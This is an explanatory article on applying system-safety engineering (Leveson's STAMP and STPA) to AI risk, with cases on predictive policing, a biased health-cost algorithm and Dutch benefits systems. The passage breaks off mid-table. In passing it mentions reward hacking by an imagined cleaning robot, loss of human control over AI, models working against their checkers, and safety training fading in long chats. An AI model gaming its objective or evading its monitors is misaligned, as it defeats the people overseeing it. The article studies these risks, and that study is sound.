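# System safety as an approach to AI risk

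## What system safety is and how it reached AI

System safety is an engineering discipline for preventing accidents in complex systems. Its practitioners first work out which states of the whole system would lead to harm, then use design, operating rules and management to keep the system out of them. Aerospace engineers created the discipline in the 1950s for the first American intercontinental missiles, and it later spread to spaceflight, medicine and other fields where software now controls much of the equipment. Several researchers argue for handling the risks of artificial intelligence the same way.

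Most research called "AI safety" is technical AI safety, which focuses on the model itself. Researchers train the model to do what its developers intend (alignment), measure it against benchmarks, attack it to find weak points, or put filters around it. Critics from system safety argue that this work cannot show a system to be safe, because harm arises from the model's interactions with users, staff, data, deadlines and laws. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes the field's core assumption as the view that no choice about the model or algorithm alone can safeguard an AI system. The analysis must also cover the setting in which people use the system, the people it affects and the institutions around it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to a common score for model performance, argues that a system that causes harm is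 unsafe however well its model scores. The paper accepts that good fairness or alignment results are necessary but denies that they establish safety.

### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT. Her example of an automatic door is enough to introduce it.

A *loss* is an outcome that the people affected find unacceptable, such as death, injury, wrecked property, a failed mission or a polluted river. For a train door, the obvious loss is a passenger falling onto the track.

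A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, writes the relation as a small formula:

*hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ accident (loss)*

A train moving with a door open is a hazard. Whether anyone falls out depends on things the door's designer can't control, such as how crowded the carriage is. This definition is deliberately narrower than the everyday one. Some engineers call anything that could do harm a hazard, but Leveson objects that nearly every state then qualifies, including an aircraft being in the air, which no designer can prevent. Trains have to move, but never with their doors open, so a designer can aim to make that state impossible.

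A *safety constraint* is a condition that must hold for the system to stay out of a hazard. For example, a train's doors must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform. Constraints can conflict. If a carriage catches fire between stations, the doors must open away from a platform so that passengers can get out. Someone has to reconcile these two constraints before the train carries anyone.

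Hardware alone is unlikely to resolve that conflict. The answer might involve an emergency handle, a driver who releases the doors, training on when to release them, a company that pays for the training and an inspector who checks. Technical parts, people and institutions that together produce an outcome form a *sociotechnical system*. Dobbe likewise defines an AI system as a combination of technical artefacts, human agents and institutions, in which the artefacts automate or support decisions.

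If the same door were in an office block, the worst case would be a fire with people trapped inside, so a sensible constraint would be that the door opens whenever someone presses the button. A door that followed that rule on a moving train could kill someone. An engineer therefore can't tell whether a door is safe by inspecting the door alone. Safety is an *emergent property*, which means that it arises from the interaction of parts and can't be found in any one of them. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson compares it to the shape of an apple, which has no meaning at the level of the apple's cells. The argument about AI is that inspecting a model alone likewise can't establish whether it is safe. It is unclear how far the comparison holds, since a door has one job and a general-purpose model has thousands.

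The analyst chooses where to draw the system's boundary, and the analysis depends on that choice. Leveson advises including whatever conditions the designer has some control over. A door manufacturer, a railway company and a regulator control different things, so each is responsible for different hazards.

### From missiles to software

Before the 1940s, engineers made machines safe largely by trial and error. In aviation this was called fly-fix-fly. *The History of System Safety* describes how designers built an aircraft from the best knowledge they had, flew it until a problem appeared or it crashed, corrected the problem and flew again. More systematic methods followed, and by the end of the 1940s the US military had failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers go through a machine part by part, asking how each part could fail and how that failure would affect the rest.

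The pressure for something broader came from the US Air Force. According to Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), it lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966 in accidents that killed 8,547 people, and investigators mostly blamed the pilots. Missiles had no pilots to blame, and within eighteen months of the 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four had blown up in their silos during tests. An Air Force manual that Leveson quotes describes an accident in one silo. The designers of its elevator had chosen the counterweights only for raising a fuelled missile to the surface for firing, but in a test the fuelled missile also had to be lowered. The drive mechanism held the missile until the last five feet, and then it dropped. Every designer and manager on the project was responsible for safety in his own area, and problems where those areas met went unnoticed.

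Repairs would have cost so much that the military retired the weapon early and sped up work on its successor, Minuteman. Minuteman became the first weapon with a formal system safety programme in its contract. The name "system safety" may come from a 1954 paper by the aviation safety engineer C. O. Miller. The Air Force issued the first system safety specification in 1962, and from 1969 the Department of Defense required a system safety programme for everything it bought. NASA adopted the practice after the 1967 fire that killed three Apollo astronauts.

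Fault tree analysis also dates from these missile programmes. The analyst puts the accident at the top of the page and works down through the combinations of failures, joined by AND and OR, that could produce it. According to a TU Delft poster on the history of safety science, the Air Force commissioned the method to prevent accidental launches. It began as a tool of system safety, Leveson's own discipline, but she now considers it outdated.

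Leveson objects to what such methods assume. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists the assumptions that parts behave the same way alone as they do in the whole, that they work independently of one another, and that failures occur regularly enough to be described statistically. Valves and relays roughly meet these conditions. Software does not meet the last one, because it does not wear out and it carries out its instructions even when they are wrong for the circumstances. It can also undermine independence. Nuclear engineers could calculate very low accident probabilities because the barriers in a reactor worked on different physical principles and were unlikely to fail together, but Leveson notes that replacing physical devices with software invalidates that assumption.

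Leveson and Thomas give a harmless example from the coast of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When customers drove the cars onto a ferry and switched off their engines, the ferry's movement triggered the devices. No part was broken, but ferry traffic stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Leveson acknowledges that the older methods, which relied on component reliability, worked in commercial aviation and nuclear power because designs there changed slowly and engineers could learn from each accident. Her case for system safety is strongest where technology is new and engineers have little experience with it, as with AI. This account of the history is largely hers, and it leads up to her own method.

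The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, argues that two features make accidents inevitable in the long run, however careful the staff. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw. The other is tight coupling, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they result from how the system works, not because they are frequent. He was also wary of added safeguards, since each is another part that can interact with the rest. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson on this point. They think an extra control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model, but they prefer a redesign that removes the hazard, because this reduces complexity as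 well as risk. The disagreement matters for AI because a common response to a dangerous model is to add another filter or monitor.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen extended the analysis to higher levels of decision-making. With Inge Svedung, he placed accidents at the bottom of a hierarchy that runs from government through regulators, company and management to staff, with information passing between levels. In 1997 he argued that organisations under cost pressure drift towards greater risk in predictable ways. Leveson built on this work, but she thought Rasmussen lost part of the benefit by keeping a chain of events at each level.

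Leveson came to the subject by chance. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, she recalls that about a week into her first academic job, an engineer at Hughes Aircraft called for help with a torpedo that had 15 microprocessors on it. She told him it sounded like a reliability problem, but he replied that it was a safety problem and that nobody else would help. By 2000 she was discouraged because engineers were diligently performing safety analyses that seemed to have little effect on accidents. In response, she developed STAMP in the early 2000s, a model in which accidents result from inadequate enforcement of safety constraints. *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes STAMP at length, along with STPA, the hazard analysis method she built on it. Her textbook, *An Introduction to System Safety Engineering*, followed in 2023.

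### The argument with technical AI safety

By then machine learning researchers had their own account of accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined them as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges when designers specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process or make other implementation errors. It sorted the problems by where the design process went wrong and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

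If the objective is wrong, the robot may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a negative side effect), or cover up a mess instead of removing it (reward hacking). If the objective is right but hard to check often, the robot must decide which stray objects to throw out without constantly asking their owners (scalable oversight). The remaining two problems arise from learning. A robot that experiments may try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and one trained in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

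Dobbe objects that this scheme concentrates on the AI component itself (its objective, data, model and task) and does not fully address how people use the system in practice, or how it interacts with other people, organisations and machines. The disagreement is about where to draw the system's boundary, not about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues expressly said that accidents can be discussed without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it can lead to imprecise speculation. They do consider the people around the robot, but mainly as something a well-designed robot must take into account. A system safety analysis would also cover who bought the robot, who works beside it, and what happens when someone reports a broken vase.

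Dobbe's chapter, written for a handbook on AI governance, takes seven lessons from Leveson's 2011 book, where they appear as corrections to assumptions that engineers commonly make. With the advice that he draws from each for AI, they run as follows:

1. Reliable components do not make a safe system, so look for hazards in the system as a whole.
2. Chains of events cannot explain complex accidents, so think in terms of sociotechnical constraints.
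3. Low probabilities are no guarantee, so spell out the conditions and assumptions that safety depends on.
4. Operator error is a product of the operator's environment, so change the environment.
5. Reliable software can still be unsafe, so include it, and the organisations behind it, in the hazard analysis.
6. Systems migrate towards higher risk, so keep watch through audits, investigations and reporting.
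7. Blame is the enemy of safety, so build an organisation in which people can speak up and learn.

Dobbe's evidence is a set of cases, including a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. He analyses all of them in hindsight, so they show that the vocabulary of system safety fits AI accidents, but not that an analysis done in advance would have prevented them. Dobbe himself calls it naive to think that the strategies can be applied straightforwardly, because AI systems are so flexible.

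Roel Dobbe works at Delft University of Technology's Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management and is particularly interested in how governments use algorithms. In 2020, he and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, known for her work on auditing AI systems, argued that technical components alone cannot explain AI accidents. Shalaleh Rismani has applied Leveson's methods to machine learning and studied how practitioners manage the risks of machine learning. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argues that alignment and fine-tuning specify what a model is supposed to do, so they describe its function and are not safety measures. Joshua Kroll is a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School.

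### Two meanings of "alternative"

People who propose system safety as an alternative to technical AI safety can mean different things by it. Some want it to replace the concern with future agents. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or from inventions that do not yet exist, especially when such questions distract from how risk arises in real systems. They think AI safety should deal with harms happening now, which fall disproportionately on already marginalised people.

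Others want to apply system safety to the risks that Kroll and colleagues set aside. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies Leveson's method to loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. One worry is that an AI can act much faster than its human supervisor, so the right command may come too late. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) contains a constraint of the same form as the rule about train doors: safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model.

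Both camps believe that safety is a property of the whole system, and Dobbe's seven lessons are compatible with either view. The first camp's argument also needs the premise that studying systems that do not yet exist is a poor use of system safety. The history of the discipline offers little support for that premise. Engineers turned to system safety because waiting for the first accident was unacceptable with nuclear weapons, and *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) estimates that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety are made early in a project, before there is anything to test. A defender of the first camp could reply that a missile still being designed had a known purpose, an owner and a planned site, and that an analyst has none of these to work with when studying an imagined future AI.

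## Why a reliable model does not make a safe system

Reliability is how well a component does what its designers built it to do. Engineers can test it on the component alone, which makes it a convenient stand-in for safety. Leveson begins her critique of traditional safety engineering with the confusion between the two. She claims that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety, and this is also the first of Dobbe's seven lessons.

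The anti-theft devices on the Washington ferry all worked, which illustrates why reliability is not enough for safety. Understanding Society's *System safety engineering* (2014) also lists cars, chemical plants and weapons as systems whose highly reliable parts can still combine to cause a destructive accident that nobody expected.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies both halves of the claim to AI. The paper responds to the first International AI Safety Report, which defined the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe thinks this definition describes the reliability of a model.

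His example of reliability without safety is facial recognition. The more accurately a system recognises faces, the more effectively people with hostile intent can use it to single out and marginalise a group, so a better component makes the loss worse. Leveson's definition of a loss covers harm whether or not anyone intended it, so the example holds even if misuse is a different problem from accidents.

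His example of safety without reliability is weather prediction in aviation. AI forecasts are sometimes wrong, and the errors cost money, but airlines can usually tolerate them because real-time measurements correct the forecast and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. The example shows that a system can be safe even if one component is fallible, though this safety still depends on reliable instruments and well-trained pilots.

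### A worked example

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to screen 1,000,000 households for fraud, and 1 percent of them (10,000) are committing it. The model has a sensitivity of 95 percent, meaning that it flags 95 percent of guilty households, and a specificity of 95 percent, meaning that it clears 95 percent of innocent ones. It flags 9,500 guilty households but also 49,500 innocent ones, because innocent households are so much more common, so about five in six flagged households have done nothing wrong.

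If the office reclaims money from everyone the model flags, it harms all 49,500 wrongly flagged households. Improving the model's specificity to 99 percent would reduce that number to 9,900. Alternatively, the office could keep the old model and require an official to check each case before reclaiming any money. If the check cleared 95 percent of the wrongly flagged households, 2,475 would be harmed.

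| Arrangement | Innocent households flagged | Innocent households told to repay |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, no check | 49,500 | 49,500 |
| Better model, no check | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Old model, check clears 95% | 49,500 | 2,475 |
| Old model, check clears 50% | 49,500 | 24,750 |
| Better model, check clears 95% | 9,900 | 495 |

The model alone would need a specificity of 99.75 percent to match the check. But this result assumes that officials catch 95 percent of the model's mistakes, whatever caused them. That is plausible if they call the household or look at evidence the model never had. If the model flagged a family because of a wrong entry in a register, an official who consults the same register will probably miss the mistake. The check has to clear at least 80 percent of the wrongly flagged households to do better than the improved model, and safety engineers disagree about whether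 anyone can reliably measure how well such a check works. If officials approve whatever the model flags, the office will again make 49,500 wrongful demands, like those that ruined families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

The check would also take about 35 officials a year, assuming an hour for each of the 59,000 files, and they would spend most of that time on innocent households. The better model would cut the number of files to 19,400.

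Hospitals have had a similar problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a sepsis detection model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Staff had not recognised how poor it was, because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge from them how the model performs across a population. An official working through the files one by one would have the same difficulty.

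### Testing the technical vocabulary on real cases

Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents into five problems, using an imaginary cleaning robot as their example. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper from 2020, Raji and Dobbe (2024) matched three of these problems with real cases and asked what the technical description of each left out.

Raji and Dobbe use the Uber and Tesla crashes as their examples for safe exploration. News reports focused on the software. Uber's software had not identified a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and Tesla's had not distinguished the white side of a truck from the sky. Raji and Dobbe reply that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, so everyone should have expected failures and asked whether anything would catch them.

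Both companies had safeguards in place. Uber had put an operator in the car, but the operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber. The Tesla driver could override the car at any moment, a property that AI researchers call safe interruptibility. But he had come to rely on Autopilot, and the car monitored his hands on the wheel, which was a poor way to keep his attention on the road.

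Raji and Dobbe illustrate negative side effects with the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations that exposed customers' viewing records and led to a lawsuit. Amodei and colleagues meant harm that a designer overlooks, like the broken vase. Raji and Dobbe argue that companies sometimes know about the harm and accept it because it falls on people with less power. American law happens to protect video records strongly, and they doubt that Netflix would have backed down otherwise. They also include harms from building a model, such as badly paid labelling work, which no change in the model's behaviour would remove.

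Their example for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept patient records out of reach, so Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to help. It also adapted badly. A new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers based on results from 55 patients, but only four of them had lung cancer, too few to alter Watson's recommendations. The hospital's project ended without any doctor trusting the tool enough to use it on actual patients. The drug arrived in 2018 and their source for the closure is from 2017, so the drug illustrates Watson's poor adaptation but cannot explain the closure. Watson was unreliable, but the doctors' refusal to use it kept its advice away from patients, so the case also fits the other half of Leveson's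 claim.

Raji and Dobbe conclude from these cases that safety research should study engineering practice as well as theory, check its categories against real deployments, and give affected people a say in what counts as safe. They call the work an initial investigation, and a handful of cases picked to fit the categories can't show how common such failures are. The cases also don't show that the models were blameless. A car that could detect the truck might have saved an inattentive driver, but Dobbe reports elsewhere that the investigators also found Tesla's system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path.

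### Predictive policing

In predictive policing, software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Dobbe's 2022 chapter uses it to show the limits of fairness work on models. Developers can reduce the bias in a model's output, but they don't control what officers do on patrol or which records they bring back. The statistician Kristian Lum explains the mechanism in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (HRDAG is the Human Rights Data Analysis Group):

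1. Police record more crime in the places they patrol most, so those places are over-represented in the records.
2. The model learns the pattern of recorded crime and predicts more crime in the same places.
3. The police send more patrols there, and those patrols see more crime, while offences elsewhere go unrecorded.
4. The new records go back into the model, and the next round starts from a larger imbalance.

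Nothing in this loop has to malfunction. The model may predict very accurately what the police will record.

Lum and William Isaac tried this with drug crime records from Oakland, California, and the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial system. The algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods, although estimates from public health surveys showed drug use throughout the city. PredPol says in its defence that its algorithm uses no data on race, but data on where past arrests and reports came from is enough to produce this pattern. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not involve actual PredPol predictions, so it shows what the algorithm would have done, not what happened in Oakland. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac add that even initially representative data would become unrepresentative once patrols began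 to follow the predictions.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the mathematics. Their simplest model has one officer, two areas (A and B) and an urn of balls in two colours, one for each area. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If he discovers a crime, he adds another ball of that colour. Write *n* for the number of balls an area has and *λ* for the chance that a visit there uncovers a crime. Whenever the officer adds a ball, the chance that it belongs to A is

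*n*<sub>A</sub>*λ*<sub>A</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub>*λ*<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>*λ*<sub>B</sub>)

The *n*'s cause the problem because they make past patrols count as evidence about crime. If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn settles on a random split that depends on the balls it started with, and the officer never learns that the areas are alike. If the rates are 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, then with probability 1 he ends up going only to B. If he patrolled in proportion to crime, about 52 percent of his visits would be to B.

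This result holds in the limit, and the drift is slow because the rates are so close. In a rough calculation that starts from ten balls of each colour and ignores chance, B reaches twice A's total only after about 30,000 recorded crimes. PredPol gives recent crimes more weight than old ones, so the urn doesn't show how fast a real system would run away. Ensign and colleagues also found that crimes reported by residents weaken the loop without removing it, and that a change to the model's input data stops it.

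*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares predictive policing with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers to wherever simple statistics show the most past crime, over 300 simulated days of patrols in Baltimore. Both produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some runs the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

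Evidence from real patrols is more limited. Semsar and colleagues discuss a randomised trial that compared days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. The trial found no significant racial difference in arrests, but it didn't track the effects of long-term use, when the feedback loop would appear.

The Baltimore result partly supports the system safety argument. If the older method has the same loop, the hazard comes from a police force gathering its own evidence about where to go, and giving up AI would not remove it. But the result is also a reason not to assume in advance whom the loop will hurt.

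### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had unusual access to one widely used algorithm. They could compare its scores with what later happened to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

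The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care. Datasets don't record need directly, so the developers trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical costs, without using race as an input. It predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, the next year's costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

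Yet costs don't measure need equally well for everyone. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, for reasons that may include poorer access to care, lower trust in it and different treatment by doctors. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to be identified, the Black share of this group would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that the algorithm would have passed an ordinary test of predictive validity.

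The hospital also had a human check. Doctors received information about patients with scores above the 55th percentile and decided whether to propose them for the programme. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking the sickest among them would have given 26.9 percent. The doctors therefore corrected very little, which is worrying for a benefits office that relies on its officials to correct 95 percent of mistakes.

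Changing what the model predicted helped far more. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer, which had confirmed the bias on 3.7 million of its own patients. They kept the algorithm's structure but had it predict a mix of cost and health instead of cost alone. This reduced the bias by 84 percent.

Technical researchers can fairly call this a technical problem. It fits a category that Amodei and colleagues had described, the wrong objective, and the remedy was a better objective. But finding the fault required knowing how illness leads to spending in American medicine, and nobody could have found it by studying the algorithm's accuracy. Correcting it everywhere also takes more than publishing a fix. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use five years later.

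### Why the model still matters

Leveson's claim is compatible with work on models, which still matters in the benefits office. The office made the fewest wrongful demands when it had both the better model and the check. The better model also left officials with fewer files, so they had more time for each.

Some failures can only be prevented inside the model. Amodei and colleagues observed that a system with direct control over machinery can do harm that people may be unable to correct or oversee, whereas people can refuse the advice of a system that only makes recommendations. Outputs that are dangerous in themselves also have to be prevented inside the model, because once it has given someone working instructions for a weapon, a later check is too late. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University reports a similar argument from supporters of rules aimed at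 models, who think safeguards at training and release can reduce many later misuses at once.

The essay leans towards the critics. It warns that harm may not fall even if each company reduces the hazards of its own component, because nobody is looking at how the components interact. In one of its examples, a user talks to a chatbot for longer than its developers planned for, and the model's safety training loses its effect. The example is a good argument for looking beyond the model, but it also shows a weakness in the model that somebody ought to fix.

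A harder problem for system safety is that safeguards are components too. The official in the benefits office, the managers at Uber and the airline pilot all have to do their jobs reliably, or the fallible model becomes dangerous. Reliability is therefore unnecessary in any one component only while something else reliably enforces the safety constraint.

Leveson's tradition offers a partial answer, which is to rely less on backups. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) recommends removing hazards by other means where possible, for example by decoupling parts or fitting interlocks, which block an action until some condition is met. The benefits office could keep the model's scores away from the payment system, so that no flag could trigger a demand, and build the payment system to refuse any demand without a signed finding of fraud. These measures must also work, but engineers can test a simple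 interlock far more thoroughly than they can test a model or an overworked official. However, the interlock would not detect whether the official had read the file before signing.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, contrast "safe AI" with "safe use of AI", terms they take from Winther and Fredriksen. Pursuing safe AI means trying to make the model itself trustworthy, while pursuing safe use of AI means treating the model as an untrusted black box and building a system around it that checks its outputs and stays safe when it is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to pursue safe use. They call internal tuning of models "welcome and necessary" but insufficient, and they regard the alignment of opaque models as intractable. Their paper is a two-page position statement, so they assert this last point more than they demonstrate it.

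Bloomfield and Rushby's advice is easiest to follow when AI is a small part of the system. In a self-driving car with plenty of conventional engineering, designers can put guards around the AI and say fairly precisely what those guards must prevent. The advice is harder to follow when a language model does nearly all the work. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that correct behaviour is then difficult to specify or check, and that the checker will probably have to be an AI as well. They ask for checkers that differ from the models they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable. Using AI safely in such a system requires at least one AI that is itself safe, and this requirement would be even harder to meet if the model worked against its checkers.

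## Safety as a problem of control

A safeguard around a fallible AI model, whether an official, an interlock or a second AI, is useful only if it can detect trouble and act on it. Leveson's accident model, STAMP, extends that requirement to every part of a system, up to the government. It treats enforcing safety constraints as a control problem, like a thermostat controlling the temperature of a room. Leveson introduced STAMP in 2004 in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*.

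### The control loop

A control loop has four elements. A *controller* sends a *command* to a *controlled process* and receives *feedback* about the process. In a heated room, the thermostat is the controller, switching the boiler on or off is the command, the room is the process, and the thermometer reading is the feedback. A person, an office or a ministry can also be a controller.

A few symbols help to describe the loop. Write *x* for the actual state of the process, *u* for the command, *y* for what the controller observes and *m* for the controller's estimate of *x*. *S* is the set of safe states, and *x* must stay inside it. Leveson takes four conditions for effective control from the cybernetician Ross Ashby. In these symbols, a controller needs:

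1. A goal, which for safety is to keep *x* in *S*.
2. The ability to act, so that *u* can change *x* enough to keep it in *S*.
3. The ability to observe, so that *y* depends on *x* closely enough to give warning before *x* leaves *S*.
4. A model of the process, good enough that a command that suits *m* also suits *x*.

The controller has no direct access to *x*. It receives *y*, updates *m* and chooses a *u* that suits *m*. If *m* is wrong, the controller can follow its instructions perfectly and still push *x* out of *S*. Leveson thinks accidents most often happen this way, particularly those arising from interactions between components.

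### An accident without a broken part

Her example is a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It had just added the catalyst and was only beginning to increase the water flow. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, which kept the water flow low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

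Leaving the controls alone is sensible if the plant is running steadily, and the program in effect treated the plant as steady (*m*). But the catalyst was already in and the reaction was heating up with too little cooling (*x*), so the command was disastrous. Every part, including the software, did what its designers had specified. The design lacked a constraint that water must be flowing whenever catalyst enters the reactor. Engineers could have enforced it by making the software always open the water valve first.

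Feedback can also mislead a controller. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and their instruments wrongly indicated that it had. The designers had wired the indicator to the valve's power supply instead of to its position. In the notation, *y* depended on *u* and not on *x*, so the operators were only seeing their own command. They might have coped with the valve's failure if they had known about it.

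Leveson applies the same reasoning to software that only gives advice. She argues that such software controls the process indirectly, because its advice shapes the human's understanding of the process. She therefore rejects the argument, sometimes made by developers, that the software isn't critical to safety because a human makes the decision. The Dutch risk models discussed below were advisory software of this kind.

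### The cost of late feedback

Accurate feedback may still arrive too late. Suppose a flawed rule causes an agency to wrongly stop payments to 200 more families at the start of every month, and each family loses €1,000 for every month without payment. After *D* months the agency discovers the flaw and restores all payments. The first 200 families have then lost *D* months of payments, the next 200 have lost *D* − 1, and so on, so the total loss in euros is

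200 × 1,000 × *D*(*D* + 1)/2

| Delay before the agency finds out | Families affected | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 400 | €0.6 million |
| 6 months | 1,200 | €4.2 million |
| 24 months | 4,800 | €60 million |

A delay twelve times as long makes the loss a hundred times as large, because more families lose payments and the first families affected wait longer for a correction. The example also assumes, generously, that the agency fixes the rule itself. If officials corrected only the cases of families who appealed, the rule would continue to stop payments to 200 more families every month.

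Leveson notes that official standards can take years to develop or change, so they may lag behind the technology. A common remedy is to give more control to people lower in the hierarchy, who get information sooner. This helps only if they also have the power to act on that information.

### From caseworker to parliament

Each controller is also part of a process that someone else controls. In a benefits agency, a model's score influences a caseworker's decisions about families. Managers control caseworkers through instructions, targets and staffing, and learn about their work from reports and complaints. Regulators and courts control the agency through rulings and penalties, and learn about it from inspections and appeals. Parliament passes the laws and sets the budgets, and gets feedback from government reports, hearings and, as Leveson adds, accidents. This hierarchy is the *control structure*.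 Leveson draws a parallel hierarchy for the system's developers, because developers have to tell operators what they assumed, and operators have to tell developers what happens in use.

The state *x* differs at each level. For a caseworker it might be whether a family's application is correct, for a manager how caseworkers treat families, and for parliament how the law affects people. A caseworker can therefore know whether every application is correct while parliament does not know how its law affects people.

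*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) traces one accident up through the levels of control. In 2014 a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, exploded during a restart. Operators were warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The operators thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, so they added heat. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots that formed. A protection system then closed the gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare. This trapped the gas the reaction was producing.

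The operators' managers had assigned people to the restart who lacked the qualifications that Shell's own safety report required, and had let operators without the necessary experience write the instructions. The change in the catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites, but the staff at Moerdijk still believed that a runaway reaction was impossible. Government inspectors were short of resources and mostly checked that the company had the right documents. Designers and operators shared the false belief about the catalyst, so a second operator checking the first would probably have approved the extra heat.

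### Chains of events and root causes

Investigators have traditionally explained accidents as chains of events, in which one failure leads to the next until someone gets hurt. They look for the "root cause" at the start of the chain. Leveson objects that a chain has no natural start, because an investigator can always add an earlier event. The root cause is the event where the investigator stopped, and an investigator who wants someone to blame will tend to stop at the first suitable person.

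Leveson illustrates this with an American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked to approach via a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer interpreted this as a different beacon, called Romeo, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. The events are undisputed, but Leveson lists seven explanations for why the request led the pilot to type "R". Among them are that the crew skipped a check, that the chart labelled Rozo "R" although the computer required the full name, that the airline had not warned its pilots about duplicate names, and that no international standard covered navigation databases. Each explanation is logically sufficient and leads to a different remedy.

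A STAMP analysis keeps all seven explanations and assigns each to the level of the control structure where it belongs. It also keeps the chain of events, and in her 2026 paper Leveson describes her approach as an extension of the older one. When a worn-out valve bursts, the chain of events may be enough to explain the accident. But an investigator with seven explanations has to decide which matter most, instead of stopping at the pilot and having one thing to fix. Leveson reports that ranking recommendations was easy with a finished STAMP model, but concedes that judgements of each factor's importance are often subjective.

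### Three Dutch systems

Dobbe applies the four conditions to the Netherlands in a passage that moves quickly from a system called SyRI to the childcare benefits scandal. SyRI and the model used in the scandal were separate systems, and the tax authority also kept a third, a fraud blacklist called the FSV.

| | SyRI | Risk classification model | FSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Minister of Social Affairs, for groups of agencies | Benefits department of the tax authority | Tax authority |
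| Purpose | Pick out people to investigate for fraud | Pick out benefit applications for a manual check | List suspected fraudsters |
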